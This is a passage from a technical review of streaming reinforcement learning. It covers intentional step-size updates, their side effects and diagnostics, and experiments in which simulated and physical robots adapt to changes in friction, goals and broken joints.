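| Layer normalization | 2,323 / 2,541 | 2,691 / 2,666 | 1,696 / 737 | 2,776 / 651 |

The gain is clearest without reward scaling. This is expected from the formulas, since the critic's change is proportional to the error and the actor divides by the error's usual size. On a fifth body, HumanoidStandup, Intentional AC scored about 235,000 without reward scaling and 189,000 with it.

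Observation normalization still matters, probably because the rule sets the total change in a prediction but not how that change is divided among the inputs. With a joint angle of 0.1 and a velocity of 50, plain NLMS would give the velocity's weight a share of the correction 250,000 times as large as the angle's weight gets. Scaling each weight's gradient reduces this ratio only to about 500. For the same reason, intentional updates do not solve the problem in Sutton's 20-input experiment, where the learner has to discover which inputs matter.

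They also removed parts of the step-size rule, and performance stayed competitive without most of them. Scaling the individual weights and including σ̄ each improved the results, while clipping made almost no difference. Leaving out σ̄ gives the obvious formula and shrinks updates by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 4.8 in the cases calculated above. The agent therefore probably tolerates a somewhat smaller η on these bodies, although there is no sensitivity curve for η.

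Two baselines tested whether ordinary normalization would have been enough. One passed δz directly to RMSProp, and the other also divided the result by the squared length of δz. With five step-sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and ten runs per body, neither learned anything useful. The second baseline is a poor substitute for NLMS because a sudden increase in the error makes its update smaller.

The RMSProp baseline did not have a bounded loss derivative, which Gogianu and colleagues consider essential for streaming agents. Their experiments used Atari games, so they do not show whether a bounded derivative would have made RMSProp work on simulated bodies.

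### Do predictions change by the intended amount?

The step-size formula treats the network as linear near its current weights. To check this, Sharifnassab and colleagues divided the actual change in the output after each update by the intended change, over 5 million steps on three MuJoCo bodies. A ratio of 1 means the approximation was exact.

| | Lowest 1st percentile on any body | Highest 99th percentile on any body |
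|---|---|---|
| Change in the log-probability | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Change in the value prediction | 0.88 | 1.07 |

For at least 98% of updates, the actual change was within about 12% of the intended one. This check used λ = 0 because the rule for traces is deliberately conservative, but the agents in the main experiments used λ = 0.8. The remaining updates could number up to 100,000 per run, and a single very bad update can damage a network.

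A second check, for unusually large weight changes, divided the length of each change by the size of the error and took the ratio of the 99th percentile to the average. For the critic, this ratio was 1.84 with intentional scaling and 2.99 with a constant α = 1. For the policy, it was 2.61 with intentional scaling and 1.83 without. The rule made the critic's updates more uniform and the policy's less so, but neither had extreme values at the 99th percentile.

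### Side effects of changing α for every sample

A step-size that depends on the sample changes what the agent learns on average. With linear TD(0), dividing by ‖x‖² has the same average effect as visiting each state 1/‖x‖² times as often. Suppose an agent visits two states equally often and has one weight for both. The feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and both states have a correct value of 1. No weight fits both states. With a small constant α, the weight settles near 0.6, where the mean squared error is 0.10. With NLMS and a small η, it settles near 0.75, where the error is 0.16.

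Sharifnassab and colleagues consider this mostly harmless. An online agent has no fixed distribution of states to match and mainly needs to track a changing target. If the network has enough weights to fit every state, all the predictions can still reach their correct values, though at different speeds. The objection matters more for a small network on a fixed task.

The corresponding problem for the actor is more serious, because the step-size depends on which action the agent chose. Suppose one action has an advantage of 3 and a squared gradient of 6, and another has an advantage of 2 and a squared gradient of 1. Dividing each advantage by its squared gradient gives 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so the update favours the worse action. In the Gaussian policies used to control simulated bodies, actions far from the average usually have larger gradients, so the agent learns relatively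 less from its unusual actions.

Sharifnassab and colleagues measured this bias a million steps into training, in 30 runs on each of three bodies. In each run, they took 1,000 states and averaged the update over 1,000 sampled actions in each state. They then used cosine similarity to compare the direction of this average with that of the update without intentional scaling. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two point the same way.

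| Body | Median similarity | 5th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ant | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.26 |

On Ant, the typical update was about 51 degrees away from the unbiased direction, and in at least 1% of states the angle was more than 90 degrees. Intentional AC still did better than Stream-AC, so the bias did not prevent learning, but removing it might improve the results. That would require a step-size that depends on the state and not on the action, which Sharifnassab and colleagues leave for future work.

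The last side effect occurs where the network's output barely responds to the weights. The weight change has length η|δ|/‖g‖, so it grows as the gradient shrinks. With η = 0.1 and an error of 2, a gradient of length 2 gives a weight change of length 0.1, but a gradient of length 0.02 gives one of length 10. In both cases the prediction for the current state changes by 0.2. But the longer weight change could change the prediction for another state, where the gradient has length 20, by as much as 200.

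One safeguard is to stop the divisor from becoming much smaller than usual. With u = ‖g‖² and ū its running average, the guarded step-size is

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta}{\max\bigl(u,\ \sqrt{u\,\bar u}\bigr)}$$

If ū is 4 in the example, the weight change falls from 10 to 0.1, the same length as for a typical gradient, but the current prediction then moves by only 0.1% of its error. On the MuJoCo tasks, safeguards of this kind did not improve performance. Layer normalization may be the reason, because a layer's normalized values cannot all be close to zero or all be negative. The critic's last layer therefore always receives features with a squared length of at least 1, so the critic's gradient cannot become very small. A network without layer normalization might need the safeguard.

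### Letting a meta-gradient choose η

Intentional updates have no schedule that shrinks η over time, because an agent that keeps learning may need large updates at any point. Sharifnassab and colleagues suggest adapting η online with a meta-gradient method such as IDBD or MetaOptimize. If a large update in a flat region spoiled predictions elsewhere, the resulting errors would push η down, so the agent could respond to side effects that the formula leaves out. A learned η could also rise when the target drifts quickly and fall when noise dominates, and it might have found the smaller values that Finger-turn needed. They have not tested the combination, which would require choosing a meta-step-size again. But the meta-gradient would have much less to correct than in Metatrace or IDBD, because η already has the same meaning for small and large gradients and would only need adjusting for drift,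 noise and interference between states.

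## Robots whose floor, body or goal changes

In most of the experiments on Stream-X and intentional updates, the task stayed the same, and the drift came from the learner's own changing policy and features. A working robot also faces outside changes, such as a wet floor, a failed motor or a new place to reach. Two groups tested streaming agents on sudden changes like these in simulation. Elsayed and colleagues used a robot that learned from scratch, and Vitchutripop and colleagues used robots already trained on their tasks with PPO.

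### A floor that keeps changing its grip

The first test uses Ant, a simulated body with four legs and eight joints that earns most of its reward by moving forward. In the original version, Dohare and colleagues changed the friction between the feet and the floor every 2 million steps, to a random value between 0.02 and 2. PPO did well until the first change and got worse with each later one. It largely kept its performance when they added either continual backpropagation, which regularly reinitializes a few of the network's least-used units, or L2 regularization, which pulls the weights towards zero. PPO also collapsed after about 3 million steps when the friction stayed constant, so its decline on Ant doesn't require a changing task.

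Elsayed and colleagues alternated between two friction values, 2.0 for good grip and 0.02 for a slippery floor, every 2 million steps. A run of 20 million steps has ten periods, five on each floor. The agent received no signal when the floor changed. They ran Stream-AC, PPO and SAC 60 times each and compared the average return over the last quarter of each period.

Stream-AC recovered after every switch. In all eight periods on a floor it had seen before, its return was at least as high as on the previous visit to that floor. Between the first and fifth visits, its return rose by about 850 on the floor with good grip and about 1,000 on the slippery one. SAC learned the first floor well, but its return collapsed after the first switch and stayed low for the rest of the run. PPO did not collapse in the same way, but it did not recover and improve as Stream-AC did.

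Part of Stream-AC's rise could come from practice. By the end of its fifth visit to each floor, the agent had trained there for 10 million steps, compared with 2 million at the end of its first. Without an agent trained on one floor throughout for comparison, the results don't show how much the switches hurt performance.

This pattern of change also suits Stream-X's slowly adapting parts. The observation normalizer averages all past observations equally, so it adapts more and more slowly, and by the last period it weights both floors about equally. Elsayed and colleagues got very similar performance with averages that discount old observations over roughly 100,000 steps, so this slowness may be easy to remove. StreamingOptimizer took about 92,000 steps to recover from a large spike in the earlier example, which is less than 5% of a period here. That delay could matter much more if the floor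 changed every 50,000 steps.

### Why SAC's collapse is hard to explain

SAC's replay buffer holds a million transitions, and right after a switch almost all of them come from the old floor. After 100,000 steps, about 10% come from the new floor, and after a million steps, halfway through the period, none come from the old one. Outdated experience could therefore explain SAC's initial drop in performance, but not why it was still failing at the end of the period. It explains even less about PPO, which discards its experience after 2,048 steps.

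Elsayed and colleagues then ran SAC with seven buffer sizes from one transition to a million, again 60 times each. Smaller buffers helped in some periods, but the benefit did not grow steadily as the buffer shrank, and no size matched Stream-AC's sustained recovery. SAC also has difficulty learning without stored experience, so shrinking the buffer may have replaced one problem with another.

Outdated data does not always ruin SAC. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) tests SAC on Ant and other bodies, with friction and joint damping changing once, halfway through a million steps. The buffer held a million transitions, so it never discarded any, and by the end half of them were out of date. SAC with ordinary sampling still converged, but only because the experimenters chose the largest changes for which it would. The switch in friction from 2.0 to 0.02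 is a hundredfold change and was not chosen to ensure that SAC would converge.

Keeping old experience is useful only if the old conditions may return. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a robot car that loses or gains grip in its rear tires. If the car keeps training on outdated experience, it may take longer to stop cornering too fast. On Ant, the old floor returns, so an agent that could store what it learned about each floor would have an advantage.

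PPO's step-size may also have contributed to its weak results. In separate diagnostic runs on fixed tasks, Elsayed and colleagues used a standard PPO whose step-size shrinks linearly over training. If the friction runs did the same, α had fallen to a tenth of its initial value by the start of the last period. The friction runs also did not include PPO with continual backpropagation or L2 regularization, which had kept learning in the earlier version of the test.

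Elsayed and colleagues suggest that loss of plasticity may explain PPO's results, but note that the return curves don't establish this. They also leave open whether Stream-AC recovers by reusing what it had learned or by learning again, and whether its advantage comes from avoiding replay, from the Stream-X ingredients or from both. Running SAC with Stream-X's normalization would help separate the possible sources of that advantage.

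### A robot in a busy laboratory

Elsayed and colleagues also ran Stream-AC on a physical version of Ant. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot, which has 3D-printed legs, weighs 1.2 kilograms and costs about 2,200 dollars in parts. It runs on wall power, so it can learn for hours without charging.

Stream-AC had to turn the robot towards a fixed compass direction and keep it there. The reward was the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the target. Each episode lasted two minutes and started from a random position and direction. The agent received joint angles, motion-sensor readings, and features that a vision network with fixed weights extracted from an onboard camera. During the 11 hours of learning, people walked through the laboratory, other robots moved, and the light through the windows changed from day to night.

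Early on, the robot was often far off target. After 6 hours it tracked better but with a persistent offset, and after 10 hours the offset was almost gone. This shows that a streaming agent with a network can keep improving for many hours on real hardware.

The heading experiment is weaker evidence about adapting to change, because the correct behaviour stayed the same throughout. The camera images may not have mattered much either. The agent's inputs included the desired heading as a two-number vector. In Lupu and colleagues' own walking task, a vector of the same size encodes the angle between the robot's heading and its goal. If the heading task used the same encoding, the agent could have solved it without using the images. The experiment also had no other agent for comparison. On the same robot, SAC with a million-transition buffer learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, although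 that is a different task.

### A quadruped that loses the use of a leg

Vitchutripop and colleagues started from a trained policy. Their main robot was a simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot that had to walk to within 35 centimeters of a goal. After training it with PPO in many parallel simulations, they let each method learn from a single robot for 500,000 steps on the unchanged task, a phase they call the warm-start. Then they made one sudden change and let learning continue for another 1.5 million steps.

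The experiments covered three changes, each in separate runs. In one, the back left leg stopped responding to commands. In another, the goals moved 3 meters from their usual area. In the third, the floor became slippery, but the paper gives the new friction coefficient as −1.8, and real coefficients cannot be negative, so it is unclear how slippery the floor was.

Every 10,000 steps, they paused learning and tested the current policy on 50 episodes. The table gives the highest success rate in the tests after the change, then the average over all of them. Each figure is the mean of five runs. Adaptive ObGD is ObGD with an extra division by a running average of each weight's squared gradient, as in RMSProp.

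| Method | Broken leg | Shifted goal | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, no further learning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adam | 19% / 8% | 11% / 3% | 3% / 0.3% |
| ObGD | 94% / 64% | 81% / 31% | 42% / 11% |
| Adaptive ObGD | 97% / 75% | 66% / 18% | 37% / 10% |
| Adaptive ObGD with continual backpropagation | 92% / 70% | 60% / 25% | 34% / 15% |
| Adaptive ObGD with layer normalization | 86% / 54% | 85% / 44% | 68% / 28% |
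| Batch PPO | 41% / 11% | 6% / 1% | 0.4% / 0% |
| Batch PPO, no warm-start | 49% / 16% | 9% / 1% | 4% / 0.2% |

With a broken leg, the trained policy almost always failed, while the four methods with bounded updates reached success rates of 86% to 97%. Layer normalization gave the best results for the shifted goal and the slippery floor but the worst of the four for the broken leg.

When the goal shifts, the policy receives its new position as an input, but fails because its training never included goals in that area. The broken leg and the slippery floor instead change what the robot's actions do, and no input directly measures that change.

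The highest rates somewhat overstate every method's performance, because each is the best of 150 tests and a test of 50 episodes is noisy. If each test uses new random episodes, a policy with a constant 30% success rate would be expected to reach about 47% in its luckiest test. The averages are closer to what a robot's owner would experience, because the owner would see the bad runs as well as the lucky ones.

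### What the comparison with Adam leaves open

The optimizer may not be the cause of Adam's low scores, because the Adam agent used TD(0), which has no eligibility traces, while the ObGD agents used TD(λ). Traces alone could make a large difference when success depends on a long walk. Vitchutripop and colleagues conclude that both bounded updates and traces are critical, but they did not test Adam with traces or ObGD without them.

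The tuning also differed. The ObGD agents ran with default settings, while Adam was tuned until performance no longer collapsed badly during the warm-start. This probably favoured small step-sizes, which protect a policy that already works but may be too small to relearn walking in 1.5 million steps. Batch PPO had a similar handicap, because its tuning also had to keep the policy stable during the warm-start. Without the warm-start, it could use a somewhat larger step-size and did better on all three changes, though still far worse than the methods with bounded updates.

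Traces hurt an actor-critic trained with Adam on Ant but helped the Atari agent of Gogianu and colleagues, so it is unclear from these earlier results whether traces would have helped Adam.

The comparison with the layer-normalization variant is also confounded, because that variant had to start from a different trained network. Each starting network came from a single training run, so the five runs per method show how much adaptation varies from that network, but not whether another starting network would have adapted equally well.

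Vitchutripop and colleagues measured stability as the average change in success rate between one test and the next. With the broken leg, it was 12.4 percentage points for ObGD, 6.7 for Adaptive ObGD and 3.9 for Adam. Adam's figure is low because a robot that nearly always fails has a steady success rate. Test noise could account for all of Adaptive ObGD's figure, since a policy with a constant 75% success rate would show changes of about 7 points between independent tests of 50 episodes. ObGD's changes are larger than noise alone would produce, so it was probably less stable than Adaptive ObGD.

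### Pushing a cube and carrying a box

To test whether the results extended beyond walking, Vitchutripop and colleagues repeated the procedure with two robots that move objects. A Franka Panda arm had to push a cube to a goal on a table, and then the goal moved 15 centimeters to one side. A Unitree G1 humanoid had to carry a box from one table to another, and then some of its shoulder, hand and finger joints became stuck or weaker.

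ObGD's κ needed extensive retuning on these tasks because the agents diverged during the warm-start, before anything had changed. Continual backpropagation also needed a lower reinitialization rate. Even after tuning, ObGD sometimes collapsed during the warm-start on the cube task. The table again gives the highest success rate and then the average.

| Method | Cube, moved goal | Box, impaired joints |
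|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, no further learning | 3% | 8% |
| ObGD | 40% / 15% | 13% / 5% |
| Adaptive ObGD | 50% / 23% | 15% / 6% |
| Adaptive ObGD with continual backpropagation | 40% / 11% | 15% / 7% |
| Adaptive ObGD with layer normalization | 78% / 23% | 25% / 12% |

On the cube task, all four methods improved quickly after the goal moved, then their success rates slowly fell to around 20%. Vitchutripop and colleagues suggest that tasks like this may need more precision than walking.

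One possible cause is that the updates never become small enough. Once the arm has learned the new goal, each noisy error still moves the weights, and a slightly wrong push can leave the cube outside the target. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) presents evidence that performance under continuous change falls mainly because of instability, not because the agent loses the ability to learn. Its agents and tasks are different, so this support is indirect. Moving the cube's goal a second time would be a useful test. If the arm learned the new position as quickly as before, loss of plasticity could not be the main cause of the decline.

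On the box task, the highest success rates of 13% to 15% are no evidence of learning, because a policy with a constant 8% success rate would be expected to reach about 20% in the best of 150 tests. Those three methods averaged slightly below the 8% of the policy that had stopped learning, and only the variant with layer normalization averaged above it. That 8% is uncertain, since it amounts to four successes if it comes from a single test of 50 episodes.

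### Surviving, recovering and keeping the gain

An agent that survives a change may still learn slowly afterwards, or it may learn quickly and then lose what it gained. The usual summary numbers don't always show these differences. Suppose two robots are tested for 1.5 million steps, and their goal moves at the start of the test.

| Invented robot | Success rate over time | Highest | Average | At the end |
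|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but unstable | 80% for 300,000 steps, then 20% | 80% | 32% | 20% |
| Slow but stable | 0% for 900,000 steps, then 80% | 80% | 32% | 80% |

The two robots have the same highest and average success rates, but by the end the fast one has lost most of its skill and the slow one has kept it. The slow robot would be much more useful if the change were permanent, and the fast one if the goal moved again every 300,000 steps.

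Vitchutripop and colleagues' figures for the cube task have the same limitation. Adaptive ObGD averaged a 23% success rate both with and without layer normalization, but its highest rate was 78% with it and 50% without. Both versions then declined, which only the success rate over time shows. Elsayed and colleagues measure performance on Ant over the last quarter of each period. This shows how well the agent ended up but not how quickly it recovered, so an agent that needed 1.4 million steps to recover would score the same as one that needed 100,000.

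Continual backpropagation was the first method to recover noticeably after the quadruped's goal moved, but its highest success rate was the lowest of the four methods with bounded updates. It had also lost the most performance during the warm-start, when nothing had changed and it would have done best to leave the policy alone.

Some recent work measures these abilities separately. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) tests image classifiers and proposes a measure of how quickly a network adapts to a task from a few examples. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues distinguish loss of plasticity from forgetting, which damages old skills. They also describe a stability gap, in which performance on earlier tasks drops sharply during a transition and later recovers.

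Returning to an earlier task tests retention, but the difficulty of the test depends on what happens in between. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) uses a sequence of five tasks and then repeats it, so the agent faces four other tasks before each return. On Ant, the agent faces only one other floor before returning, so it has less opportunity to forget.

The three abilities also call for different step-sizes. Large updates help just after a change, while smaller ones help to keep a policy that works, so no single α is best both right after a sudden change and during a long quiet period that follows. Neither study included an agent that learns its step-size. Such an agent could in principle raise its step-size after a change and lower it again later.

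### Tuning before the change

The quadruped results are good evidence that one setting can carry over to a new task. Elsayed and colleagues developed the default settings on simulated walking and running bodies, and these settings also worked on a different robot, with a larger network and a policy trained with PPO. But they did not carry over to moving objects, where retuning κ amounted to choosing a new step-size.

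As Meinert and colleagues point out, tuning over an agent's whole lifetime also uses information that a deployed agent would not have. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, 2024) proposes allowing only k percent of the experiment's data for tuning. In Vitchutripop and colleagues' experiments, the warm-start is a quarter of each run, so settings chosen only to keep the agent stable during it would meet this rule with k = 25. Their batch PPO did not meet the rule, because they also chose its settings to allow recovery after the change. PPO did poorly despite this advantage.

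Tuning in a simulator is another way to avoid using up the robot's life. Lupu and colleagues ran 100 settings of Sarsa(λ) ten times each in a simulated copy of the physical Ant, then used only the best setting on the robot. Its step-size was 0.0001, which with 192 active tiles gives an effective step-size of about 0.02. In all five trials, the robot learned to walk slowly within about an hour.

However, the simulation was not accurate enough to rank good candidates. Lupu and colleagues took ten walking policies that SAC had learned in simulation and ran them on the robot without further learning. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation came sixth on the robot. If the ranking of step-sizes changes in the same way, a search in simulation can rule out those that fail badly but may not find the best one for the robot.
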